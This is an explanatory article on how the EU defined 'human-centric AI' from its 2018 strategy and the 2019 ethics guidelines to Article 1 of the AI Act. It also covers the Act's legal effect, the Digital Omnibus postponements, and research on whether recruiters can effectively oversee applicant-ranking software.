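# Human-centric AI in European Union policy and law, from the 2018 strategy to the AI Act

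## Where did the phrase come from, and how did the EU define it?

Human-centric AI is the European Union's name for artificial intelligence that serves people and respects their dignity and fundamental rights. The idea is that AI is a tool whose worth depends on what it does for the people who use it or live with its effects, and that nobody should build or use it for its own sake. A bank that lets software refuse loans, for example, would have to ask whether applicants can learn the reason and reach a human being, as well as whether the software saves money. The phrase entered EU policy papers in the spring of 2018, and its meaning changed considerably within the first year. Since 2024 it has appeared in Article 1 of the AI Act, the EU's binding law on AI.

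Three institutions make most EU policy and law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and sets out policy. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, amend the proposals and adopt them together. The European Council, where heads of state or government meet, sets the EU's overall direction. In October 2017, it invited the Commission to put forward "a European approach to artificial intelligence".

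The texts these bodies produce differ greatly in legal force. A communication is a non-binding policy paper in which the Commission explains what it intends to do. A regulation, such as the AI Act, is law, and its articles set out the duties. The numbered paragraphs before the articles, called recitals, give the reasons for the law and guide its interpretation but create no duties by themselves. The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, which opens with human dignity, is binding law of the highest rank. It binds the EU institutions, and the member states when they apply EU law. The papers that defined "human-centric" in 2018 and 2019 were communications and expert advice, so their definitions had no legal force.

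### One adjective, several uses

The European Political Strategy Centre, the Commission's in-house think tank, used the phrase in the subtitle of a March 2018 note, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence: Towards a European Strategy for Human-Centric Machines*. The Commission's strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, followed on 25 April and cited the note in a footnote, without the subtitle. The footnote is attached to a remark that developed economies choose approaches to AI that reflect their own political, economic and social systems, just before a comparison with the United States and China. This placement suggests that the phrase was first used to distinguish a European approach from those of two larger competitors.

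The Commission gave the strategy three aims: to raise the Union's technological capacity and the use of AI across the economy, to prepare for social and economic change, and to ensure an ethical and legal framework in line with the Union's values and the Charter. It put investment first, seeking at least EUR 20 billion in combined public and private spending by the end of 2020. By its figures, private investment in AI in 2016 was EUR 2.4–3.2 billion in Europe and EUR 12.1–18.6 billion in North America. The strategy brought in dignity and rights by citing the Charter and Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, which founds the Union on respect for human dignity, freedom, democracy, equality, the rule of law and human rights. The Commission also made the Charter the standard for a set of AI ethics guidelines that it promised in draft by the end of the year.

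The 2018 strategy uses "human-centric" only once in its nineteen pages, in a passage on retraining workers. The Commission argued that people whose jobs may change or disappear through automation must have every opportunity to learn new skills, and it called this investment in people "a cornerstone of a human-centric, inclusive approach to AI". National schemes would provide the training, with help from European funds that were putting EUR 27 billion into skills between 2014 and 2020. The word therefore concerned what governments owe to workers, and had little to do with how engineers design a system. The Commission came closer to the later meaning in a footnote on research funding, where it named "responsible AI" as its guiding principle and explained it as "putting the human at the centre".

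The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, drawn up with the member states and issued on 7 December 2018, refers to human-centric AI in three places, with a different meaning in each. The opening page presents it as a stance towards other countries, with Europe aiming to lead the world in ethical and secure AI while "promoting a human-centric approach in the global context". Further on, "Human centric AI" is a field of research, the only example the Commission gives of a new technological paradigm that a EUR 100 million fund might support. The chapter on skills refers to "human-centred AI development", for which, the Commission wrote, ethics and other subjects outside science and engineering matter as much as computing. The plan defines none of these terms, so a reader at the time could reasonably have taken human-centric AI for a kind of technology or a diplomatic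 position.

### The expert group's two definitions

The Commission left the definition to outsiders. According to Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, it set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 and asked for two documents, the ethics guidelines and a set of recommendations on policy and investment. Nathalie Smuha coordinated the work of the 52 members. In *Algorithmic accountability*, the digital-rights organisation Access Now objected that the Commission had appointed a majority of business representatives and only a handful from civil society, which gave industry outsized influence. The draft guidelines often mention "responsible competitiveness" and the uptake of AI, which fits the complaint, but the Commission had already written in similar terms in April, before any of the members joined.

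The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) appeared on 18 December, eleven days after the coordinated plan. Its glossary, which the group's members called incomplete, defines "Human-Centric AI" as an approach that strives to ensure "that human values are always the primary consideration". The members added that people should not treat the development and use of AI as "a means in itself", but should pursue it to increase citizens' well-being. "Means" must be a slip for "end", since the main text describes AI as "not an end in itself, but rather a means".

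The group's legal argument for this definition was that all the chapters of the Charter share the principle that the human being has "a unique status of primacy" in the EU, in civil, political, economic and social matters. As a precedent, it cited the Oviedo Convention on biology and medicine, which the members of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted in 1997. The group read that convention as making fundamental rights the basis of the "primacy of the human being" at a time of technological change.

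The European Commission released the final guidelines on 8 April 2019, after the draft received more than 500 comments, according to its page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The expert group had rewritten its definition of human-centric AI for the final version. Human values should now be "central" to how people develop, deploy, use and monitor AI, through respect for fundamental rights, which the group traced to a common root in human dignity. The group also added a sentence that was not in the draft glossary, calling for consideration of the natural environment and other living beings, and for an approach that lets future generations flourish.

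By dropping "always the primary consideration", the group gave up a rule of priority. Under the December wording, human values come first whenever they conflict with something else, such as profit or speed. The word "central" does not establish which should prevail. Yet the old rule was less useful than it looks, because the glossary did not name the values. It was also stricter than the Charter tends to be. Article 24 of the Charter makes a child's best interests "a primary consideration" in actions that concern children, which leaves room for others, whereas the draft made human values "always the primary consideration".

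The glossary entry also omits well-being, which seems the more serious loss. Well-being was the only part of the definition that gave grounds for criticizing a system that violates no rights but does its users no good, such as an app that merely keeps them scrolling.

In exchange, the group got wording that lawyers can apply, because fundamental rights have a written text, courts that interpret it, and settled tests for when a public authority may limit a right. The new wording also covers more people. The December definition mentioned only the well-being of citizens, although the draft's summary used "human well-being". Most Charter rights belong to everyone, including an asylum seeker whose application an authority sorts by software.

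The sentence on nature gave prominence to an idea that the High-Level Expert Group on AI had earlier kept in the background. In December, the group had said that one "may" count harm to animals and the environment under the duty to do no harm, and had left open whether the Earth's resources have value in themselves or only for human consumption. Its members had also disagreed about whether to worry about AI systems that might one day have experiences of their own, a prospect they placed in the very distant future. Critics would later ask whether a definition centred on human beings can properly account for other beings.

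### From rights to a checklist

The guidelines move in steps from general rights to questions that a developer can answer about a particular product. In the draft, the group illustrated this with human dignity. Every human being has worth simply by being human, so people should be free to make choices about their own lives, which is the principle of autonomy. A company should therefore give them enough information to decide whether to deal with an AI system at all, which is informed consent.

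The group borrowed its principles from AI4People, a project led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. AI4People had surveyed dozens of published principles for AI and found that they fitted under four headings from medical ethics: do good, do no harm, respect autonomy and be just. It added a fifth, explicability, meaning that people can understand how a system works and who is accountable for it. The group's draft included all five, but its final guidelines list only respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The group dropped "do good", just as it dropped well-being from the glossary. Both changes made human-centric AI more about respecting limits and less about achieving benefits.

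The group derived its requirements for trustworthy AI from the principles. The draft listed ten requirements and the final text listed seven, mostly because the group merged some of them.

| Draft, December 2018 | Final, April 2019 |
|---|---|
| Governance of AI autonomy (human oversight); respect for human autonomy | Human agency and oversight |
| Robustness; safety | Technical robustness and safety |
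| Respect for privacy; data governance | Privacy and data governance |
| Transparency | Transparency |
| Design for all; non-discrimination | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| No separate requirement | Societal and environmental well-being |
| Accountability | Accountability |

The only new requirement matches the new sentence in the definition. Under it, developers should consider a system's effects on society, the environment, other living beings and future generations. Well-being, which the group had removed as the stated goal, thus returned as one of seven requirements.

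The group also changed what "trustworthy" covers. In December, its components were an "ethical purpose", which included obeying the law, and technical robustness. In April, the group made lawfulness a separate component, so that trustworthy AI had to be lawful, ethical and robust. Separating law from ethics makes it harder for a company to present mere legal compliance as an ethical achievement.

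The lowest level of the structure is the assessment list, a set of questions under each requirement. One requirement is human agency and oversight, which rests on the principle of autonomy. The guidelines offer three ways to organise oversight. A person can be able to intervene in every decision (human-in-the-loop), help design the system and monitor it while it runs (human-on-the-loop), or hold the broader power to decide when and whether to use it at all (human-in-command). The developer then answers questions about which arrangement is in place and whether it works. Volunteers tried out the list from June to December 2019, and the group presented a revised version in July 2020. The list is a self-assessment, so a developer who answers badly or not at all does not breach any rule. The requirements were still described as non-binding after the EU had legislated. Recital 27 of the AI Act,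 which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, refers to them as "non-binding ethical principles".

### Trust, uptake and a European brand

The Commission published a communication on the same day as the final guidelines, this time with the phrase in the title. *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (European Commission, 2019) said that the 2018 strategy "places people at the centre of the development of AI", and called the result human-centric AI. This is a generous description of the strategy. The 2018 text did appeal to Article 2 and the Charter, and it had a chapter on helping workers, but its first aim was industrial capacity, and it used "human-centric" only once, when discussing retraining.

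In 2018 the Commission wrote that the EU's regulatory framework "can set the global standard for a sustainable approach to this technology". In 2019 it reused the sentence but put it more firmly, writing that the framework "will set the global standard for human-centric AI". "Human-centric" had replaced "sustainable" as the label for the whole European approach.

In the communication, the Commission argued that developers should build the Union's values into AI to make it worthy of trust. People would then trust and use it, so society would get the benefits and European companies would get customers. The Commission also warned that citizens would be reluctant to accept the technology if companies applied it without reflection. It called ethical AI "a win-win proposition", which would establish "a brand of human-centric, trustworthy AI" and give European firms a competitive advantage.

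The middle steps in the argument are the weak ones. People can misjudge, in either direction, whether a system deserves trust, and they also use things without thinking much about trust. The High-Level Expert Group on AI had observed in December that consumers on the internet "give consent without consideration". If this is how people behave, a careless product may sell as well as a careful one, and the brand earns its owner little. The Commission also gave a non-commercial reason, calling respect for fundamental rights "essential in itself". That reason holds whatever customers do, but it supports legal duties at least as much as a voluntary brand.

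Besides its demands on rights and trust, the Commission's 2019 communication said that AI applications should aim to enhance people's abilities, "not replace them". In 2018 the Commission had forecast that AI would help to enhance people's abilities and that machines would take over some jobs and tasks. The two statements are compatible if "them" means only abilities. For example, a translator who works faster with software keeps the skill, but the agency may need fewer translators. If the 2019 demand also means that AI should not take people's place at work, it contradicts the 2018 forecast. The Commission gave no test for telling enhancement from replacement, and it asked only that applications "aim" to enhance abilities and not replace them.

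It did endorse the seven requirements and encouraged companies and public bodies to apply them. It also stated that the guidelines created no new legal obligations. It planned to seek a consensus on human-centric AI through the G7 and G20, and to compare guidelines with countries such as Japan, Canada and Singapore.

By the evening of 8 April 2019, the EU had two accounts of human-centric AI. The expert group's account centred on respect for fundamental rights. The Commission described AI as "a tool that has to serve people" and named greater human well-being as its final goal, which the experts had just removed from their glossary. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, later used the expert group's definition in its own glossary, while recital 6 of the AI Act adopted the Commission's sentence about AI as a tool.

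## How did the phrase get into Article 1 of the AI Act?

On 19 February 2020, ten months after its 2019 communication, the Commission put forward the idea of a law in a consultation document, the *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*. The paper aimed to promote the uptake of AI and to deal with the risks of some of its uses. In it the Commission strongly supported "a human-centric approach" and cited the communication as its basis.

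The phrase has its most concrete meaning in a passage on human oversight. The Commission wrote that human-centric AI requires "an appropriate involvement by human beings" in high-risk applications, such as software for recruitment, and gave examples. An authority might let only a human official reject a claim for social security benefits. A bank's software might refuse a credit card application at once, provided a person could review the refusal afterwards. A driverless car might have a stop button, or stop by itself when poor visibility makes its sensors less reliable. The Commission used the phrase more loosely in the paper's conclusion, where it wrote that AI offers many benefits provided it is "human-centric, ethical, sustainable and respects fundamental rights and values". This lists respect for rights separately, although the expert group had defined human-centric AI by that respect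 less than a year before.

The Commission also worked out which of the expert group's seven requirements could become law. More than 350 organisations had tested the group's assessment list, and their feedback suggested that existing law already reflected several of the requirements, but that many sectors had no specific rules on transparency, traceability and human oversight. The Commission therefore considered binding rules for high-risk applications, covering training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight, with special rules for uses such as remote facial recognition. Privacy and non-discrimination were included under training data, but societal and environmental well-being had no heading of its own. Companies with less risky products could choose to apply for a quality label.

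The consultation drew 1,215 contributions, and the Commission reported general agreement that it should act. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) followed on 21 April. In the explanatory memorandum, which sets out the reasons for the proposal, the Commission wrote that AI should be "a tool for people", with the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being, and that rules for AI should therefore be "human centric" so that people can trust the technology. The White Paper had applied the adjective to AI itself rather than to the rules.

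An explanatory memorandum does not become part of the law, so it matters more that the phrase was missing from the provisions on the law's purpose. The Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a working table for comments on the proposal, reproduces the Commission's Article 1, which begins "This Regulation lays down" and lists the rules without stating a purpose. Recital 1 did state one, but it concerned the internal market, the area in which goods and services move freely between member states. In recital 5, the Commission described the AI it wanted Europe to lead in as "secure, trustworthy and ethical".

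The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022 and left Article 1 without a purpose clause. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) adds a reference to the expert group's guidelines in recital 5. Near the front, the phrase "human-centric approach" appears only in the covering note, which records that ministers supported such an approach.

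### What Parliament wanted

The European Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023 (European Parliament, 2024). In recital 1, it moved the internal market from the beginning of the sentence to the end. The law was now meant first to encourage the uptake of "human centric and trustworthy" AI and to give a high level of protection to health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment. Supporting innovation and improving the internal market came after these aims. Parliament rewrote Article 1 along the same lines, and *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary of its position, gives the same aim. Parliament therefore added the phrase to Article 1, although the Commission had already used it in its 2018 strategy.

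Parliament also added a recital, 4a, on what human-centric AI is. Its first sentence begins almost exactly like one in the White Paper, about the major impact of AI on society and the need to build trust. The new text says that AI should be "a human-centric technology" that does not "substitute human autonomy" (evidently meaning replace it) or take away people's individual freedom, and that it should "primarily serve the needs of the society and the common good".

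The words on autonomy would have limited even useful systems. Suppose a job centre lets software assign each unemployed person to a training course without offering a choice. The courses may suit people well, but the software has still replaced their own decision. The words on the common good set a priority, as the expert group's definition had done until the group removed "always the primary consideration". Parliament's different priority was society, whose needs can conflict with individual freedom, for example when researchers want health records that patients would rather keep private. The recital contains no rule for such a conflict.

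Article 4a was the more ambitious amendment. It covered all "operators", a term that includes providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them professionally. It would have required them to "make their best efforts" to develop and use AI in line with six general principles that promote "a coherent human-centric European approach". These principles are the expert group's requirements, leaving out accountability. Because the duty was only to make best efforts, an operator who tried seriously and failed would not have broken it.

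Parliament attached a short explanation to each principle. Under the principle of human agency and oversight, people should develop and use AI as "a tool that serves people", that respects dignity and personal autonomy, and that humans can control and oversee. This explanation is close to a definition of human-centric AI, and it would have been in an article of the Act.

The duty's effect would have depended on the kind of system. It would have added very little for high-risk systems, because under paragraph 2 their providers and deployers would have complied with the principles by meeting the detailed requirements that already applied to them. Providers of foundation models, the large models that other products build on, would likewise have complied by following their own set of rules.

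Most AI systems belong to neither group, and the duty could have mattered for them. The Commission's proposal placed few if any duties on a company that recommends music, for example, whereas Article 4a would have required it to try to make its system fair, explainable and environmentally friendly. Yet paragraph 2 allowed such companies to apply the principles through existing transparency rules, technical standards or codes of conduct, "without creating new obligations under this Regulation", which is hard to reconcile with "shall" in paragraph 1. The more natural reading is that Parliament wanted a common statement of principle that did not burden low-risk products, in which case an authority could hardly have fined the music company for ignoring it. The article could also be read as a real duty that left companies free to choose how to meet it.

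Paragraph 3 was firmer than paragraph 1. It would have required the Commission to include the principles in its requests for technical standards, and the European standards bodies to treat them as "outcome-based objectives" when drafting standards for high-risk systems. Companies use such standards to show that they comply with the law. The principle of social and environmental well-being could therefore have influenced the design of a recruitment tool through the standards, even if nobody enforced paragraph 1.

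The drafting was not always careful. In the matching recital, 9a, the members wrote that "AI systems should make best efforts", which puts the duty on the software.

### What the negotiators kept

The institutions reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023. According to European Sources Online, Parliament endorsed the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and the Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July.

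According to the purpose clause reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 1* page, the Act is meant to make the internal market work better and to increase the uptake of AI that is "human-centric and trustworthy", "while ensuring a high level of protection" for health, safety and fundamental rights, and to support innovation.

Article 1 again begins with the internal market, as it did in the Commission's proposal, probably because of the Act's legal basis. The EU adopted most of the Act under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows measures that help the internal market work, so it was prudent to state that aim first. In practice, this aim means that a company can sell a compliant system across the Union, and that a member state may not add its own restrictions unless the Act allows them.

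"Uptake" means that more people and organisations use AI. The adjectives "human-centric" and "trustworthy" limit the kind of AI whose use the EU wants to promote. The clause turns the 2019 communication's argument that trust leads to use into an aim of the law.

The part on protection differs from Parliament's version in two words, "while" and "including". Parliament had joined protection to uptake with "and", as an equal purpose, whereas the final clause uses "while". One can read this as demoting protection, or as making it a condition that uptake must always meet. Recital 1 of the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists protection against harmful effects alongside the other purposes, which counts somewhat against demotion. Parliament had also listed democracy, the rule of law and the environment next to fundamental rights, but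 the final clause protects rights in the Charter, "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". This looks narrower, at least for the environment, since the Charter requires the EU to build environmental protection into its policies but gives nobody an individual right to it.

Support for innovation comes last, as an accompanying aim. Article 1(2) lists measures for this, with a particular focus on small companies and start-ups. When the European Parliament and Council of the European Union (2026) amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, they restated the aims for the internal market, uptake and protection in the same order.

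The best-efforts duty was in Parliament's Article 4a, which the negotiators dropped, and it does not appear in Article 1 of the adopted Act. The two articles are easy to confuse because Parliament used "human-centric" and "trustworthy" in both. Paragraph 1 of the adopted Article 1 states the purpose, and paragraph 2 lists seven sets of rules, from prohibitions to support for innovation.

The negotiators met in private, so their reasons can only be inferred. The Commission had defended its proposal as one that imposes burdens only where AI is likely to pose high risks, and a duty on every operator fits badly with that. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the negotiators kept a duty from the neighbouring Article 4b that requires providers and deployers of any AI system to ensure that their staff understand AI. Article 4a was also so hedged that Parliament gave up little enforceable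 law by dropping it, apart from the instructions on standards, and this probably mattered too.

The principles moved to recital 27 as non-binding guidance, with accountability back on the list. The negotiators kept Parliament's explanations of the other six with modest changes, mainly replacing "shall be developed and used" with "are developed and used". They added no explanation of accountability, so the recital explains only the six principles from Article 4a. Parliament would have required standards bodies to take the principles into account, but the recital only encourages them to do so. The wording on the guidelines as a whole also became weaker. Parliament wanted common standards for high-risk systems to be "consistent with" the guidelines, while under recital 7 the rules should "take into account" the guidelines.

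Recital 6 replaced Parliament's recital 4a and is the nearest thing in the Act to a definition of human-centric AI.

| Parliament's recital 4a (June 2023) | Recital 6 of the Act (2024) |
|---|---|
| AI should be "a human-centric technology" | The same |
| It should not "substitute human autonomy or assume the loss of individual freedom" | No counterpart |
| It should "primarily serve the needs of the society and the common good" | It should "serve as a tool for people" |
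| No counterpart | Its "ultimate aim" is "increasing human well-being" |
| Refers to Union values, the Charter and international human rights law | Refers to Union values and the Charter |

The new sentence in recital 6 closely follows the 2019 communication ("a tool that has to serve people"), and the Commission had repeated the idea in its 2021 memorandum. Recital 6 therefore opens like the White Paper, takes "human-centric technology" from Parliament and ends with the Commission's 2019 language.

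The change of ending matters because Parliament had named things that AI should not do to people, and the negotiators replaced them with a goal. A care home might, for example, use software to decide when residents eat, sleep and go out. If the residents became healthier, the home could claim to have increased human well-being, although it had taken over decisions that used to be theirs. The residents could have answered that claim directly with recital 4a, but under recital 6 they would have to rely on the general reference to fundamental rights in its first sentence.

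Besides Article 1(1), the phrase appears in recitals 1, 6, 8, 27 and 176. Recital 1 contains a longer version of the purpose clause, and recital 176 repeats the clause to explain why the EU, rather than each member state, should act. Recital 27 states that the expert group's guidelines help in designing human-centric AI. Recital 8 concerns Europe's place in the world. In Parliament's version of that passage, the aim was to promote "the AI made in Europe", and the negotiators changed this to "the European human-centric approach to AI".

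## What does the phrase do in law?

Building or using AI that is not human-centric does not in itself break the AI Act. The phrase appears in only one article, Article 1(1), which states the law's purpose and imposes no duties. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the Act's first chapter as amended in July 2026, in which Article 3 defines dozens of terms, including "deep fake" and "sandbox plan", but not "human-centric". Article 99 lists the breaches that carry the Act's standard fines, and Article 1 is not on the list.

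A private person can rely on a provision of EU law in court only if it is clear, precise and unconditional, and a general statement of purpose does not meet that test. A rejected job applicant could not win a case by showing that the employer's software was not human-centric, and would have to rely on one of the Act's later articles.

### Purpose as an aid to interpretation

The phrase can still have an indirect effect. When a provision is unclear, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considers its wording, its context and the aims of the law. Article 1(1) is good evidence of those aims. The Court also considers recitals, within limits. In *Nilsson* (1998), it held that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from a law's provisions. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), it added that a recital cannot justify a reading clearly contrary to a provision's wording.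 Recital 6, with its "tool for people", can therefore help a court choose between two readings that the words of a provision allow, but it cannot add a duty to make AI serve people.

The Act leaves some room for this kind of argument. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify its risks and reduce them until what remains is "acceptable". But Article 9(3) limits these risks to those the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, point out that this limit is ambiguous. Suppose that recruitment software judges people with unusual careers badly and that no redesign or warning helps. The provider might be free to ignore the risk, or might be unable to sell the software lawfully if the risk is unacceptable.

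Smuha and Yeung think the legislators' stated intent favours the stricter reading. Article 1(1) supports them, since ignoring a serious risk is hard to reconcile with "a high level of protection". A provider's lawyer could cite the same clause's references to innovation and the internal market, though probably with less success. In either case, the argument depends on the words about protection, and "human-centric" adds little because the Act contains no test of what the word requires.

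Neither the Court nor its Advocates General, who advise it on cases, appear to have relied on Article 1(1) or recital 6 so far. Most of the duties that could lead to a dispute involving either one do not apply yet.

### A law modelled on product safety

How far the later articles protect people depends partly on the EU's power to legislate, which is limited to what the treaties allow. The EU based most of the Act on its power over the internal market, and some rules on police use of biometric data, such as face scans, on its power over data protection. According to Smuha and Yeung, it is uncertain whether these powers cover AI in the public sector or aims unrelated to the market, so someone could ask the Court to annul parts of the Act. In 2000 the Court annulled a directive on tobacco advertising because the directive went beyond the internal-market power.

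Smuha coordinated the expert group and Yeung was a member of it, so neither is hostile to the project, but they conclude that the Act "may deliver far less than it promises". Their main complaint is that it is modelled on the EU's safety law for products such as toys and lifts. Most providers check their own system, sign a declaration that it complies and put the CE mark on it. Among the high-risk uses in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive areas, only certain biometric systems need an outside assessor. A provider can also follow standards from the European standards bodies, in which case anyone who alleges a breach has to prove it. Public authorities mostly step in afterwards, when they suspect a problem.

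This leaves the provider to judge how much risk to other people's rights is acceptable. An engineer can measure how often a lift door jams, but no comparable measure exists for an acceptable risk of discrimination, and the people who bear the risk may disagree with the provider. As evidence against self-assessment, Smuha and Yeung cite Larson and Jordan's (2018) comparison of toy recalls over two years. Recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where makers certify their own toys, than in the United States, where an independent body must check them. However, watchful authorities also produce more recalls, and findings about toys may not apply to recruitment software.

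The individual's weak position seems to result more from the choice of a product-safety model than from the legal basis, the internal-market power. The EU's 1995 data protection directive rested on the same power, and it gave people rights, such as the right to see the data a company held about them. But the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act gave no rights to the people subject to AI systems. Parliament pressed for remedies, and the final Act contains a right to complain to an authority (Article 85) and a right to an explanation (Article 86).

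### Software that ranks job applicants

If a supermarket chain uses software from an outside company to rank 400 applications for ten jobs, the software is a high-risk system, because Annex III includes systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The software company is the provider and the supermarket is the deployer. A provider can avoid the high-risk duties by showing that its system poses no significant risk, but this exception does not cover systems that profile people. Ranking applicants by their personal data will almost always count as profiling.

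The table compares the promises EU institutions have made under the phrase "human-centric AI" with the 2024 AI Act. The dates are those that apply since the 2026 amendments.

| Promise | Provision | Who owes the duty | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Article 14: a design that people can oversee | Software company | 2 December 2027 |
| Human control | Article 26: a competent overseer with authority | Employer | 2 December 2027 |
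| Non-discrimination | Article 10: checking data for bias | Software company | 2 December 2027 |
| Transparency | Article 26: telling applicants about the system | Employer | 2 December 2027 |
| Redress | Article 86: explaining a decision | Employer | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| Respect for rights in general | Article 27: impact assessment | Public employers and private providers of public services | 2 December 2027 |
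| Well-being | None | Nobody | – |
| Enhancing people, not replacing them | None | Nobody | – |

Article 10 requires the software company to use relevant and sufficiently representative data, to look for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and to take measures against them. For example, if the supermarket's managers have hired few women, a program trained on their choices may learn to rank women lower. The duty concerns the data and does not guarantee a fair ranking. An applicant who still suffers discrimination has to rely on equality law, which already binds the supermarket.

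Article 5 bans a few practices. Since 2 February 2025, employers may not use AI to infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines from that month extend the ban to recruitment. Software that marks applicants down for looking nervous in a video interview is therefore illegal, while software that marks them down for a gap in their CV is classed as high-risk rather than banned.

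The supermarket will have to tell applicants that it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them. Stephenson Harwood's *The "Digital Omnibus" on AI* (2026) stresses that the core transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, but those duties concern other matters. One requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine. It covers a chatbot that interviews applicants, but not a program that ranks them without contacting them.

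Under Article 86, a rejected applicant can ask the supermarket for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the supermarket need not reconsider. The EU postponed part of the Act but not Article 86, which has formally applied since August 2026. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027, so an applicant who invoked the right today would probably lose.

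Until then, the applicant can turn to data-protection law, which gives extra rights against decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes a loophole here, because an employer can avoid those rights by involving a person. The Court narrowed it in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment on credit scores, holding that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could well cover a ranking that recruiters routinely follow.

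Article 27 of the AI Act requires an assessment of how a system will affect fundamental rights. A supermarket that uses software to rank job applicants is exempt as a private employer, but a city council using the same software would have to carry out the assessment. Smuha and Yeung expect the assessment to become box-ticking, because the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising AI, is to supply an automated questionnaire.

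No article enforces the last two promises in the table. The supermarket does not have to show that the software benefits anyone, and it may dismiss most of its recruiters once the software does their work, as long as someone competent remains to oversee it. Article 2(11) allows member states to keep or adopt laws that protect workers better when employers use AI, and to allow collective agreements that do the same. A country or a trade union could therefore turn "enhance, not replace" into a rule.

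### Can a recruiter really oversee the ranking?

Human oversight has more legal backing than most of these promises. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 26 requires the employer to choose an overseer with the necessary competence, training and authority.

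These are conditions for oversight, but the Act does not specify how many errors an overseer should catch. If a recruiter approves every ranking, the rankings may be good or the recruiter may not be checking them, and it is impossible to tell which from the approvals alone.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more demanding test. An effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to see when and how to step in, self-control, including the ability to sustain attention, and the right intentions. Article 14 covers power and knowledge reasonably well, but it barely covers attention and omits intentions, although a recruiter whose manager rewards speed has an incentive to accept the ranking. Knowledge is also harder to secure than it seems. A recruiter who reads only the top 30 of the 400 applications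 will not see a strong candidate in 212th place, even with a button to stop the system.

The broadest evidence comes from Vaccaro and colleagues, who in 2024 pooled 106 experiments comparing people, AI systems and combinations of the two. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Wilson and colleagues note that these losses came in decision tasks, whereas people and AI gained from working together on creative ones. Losses also occurred where the AI alone was better than the people. Wilson and colleagues infer that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. This does not follow, because the loss is relative to the AI alone, and a combination can do worse than a very good model and still make better decisions than before.

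The review applies a demanding standard, and the human-AI combinations did outperform people working without AI. It also measured how well people performed a task, whereas Article 14 is about reducing risks to health, safety and rights. An overseer who makes the average ranking slightly worse but stops the occasional discriminatory rejection may be serving the law's purpose.

An experiment at the University of Washington is closer to the supermarket's case. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between candidates for 16 occupations, some of them with advice from a simulated AI. Participants chose white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates when they had no advice or unbiased advice. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90 per cent of the time. In some conditions the bias affected even people who thought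 the advice was poor. That is a difficulty for a law that relies on overseers being aware of automation bias. However, the participants were not staff trained by an employer for oversight, as Article 26 requires, and taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made them up to 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype.

In a 2022 critique, Ben Green analysed 41 policy documents and concluded that requiring human oversight can do harm, because a public body can adopt a flawed algorithm, assign an official to oversee it and blame the official when it fails. Green would require evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on their oversight.

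The replies mostly concern design. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators caught a machine's errors, but report that training and displays of the system's confidence have helped only inconsistently. They also describe a method in which the software offers a set of answers that very probably contains the correct one. If the set contains only one answer, the software decides. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks this made joint decisions more accurate. The method would be difficult to use in recruitment, because nobody finds out how rejected applicants would have done in the job. Still, the results suggest that oversight can work when the task is designed around the overseer and tested with real users. Article 14 calls for such design but does not expressly require testing with users.

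### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus on AI on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council followed on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start.

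The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for systems in Annex III, including recruitment software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed the duties for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

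Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to AI in machines such as factory robots. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements, including human oversight, into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. If it does this faithfully, a worker beside a robot should have the same protection under the machinery law as under the AI Act.

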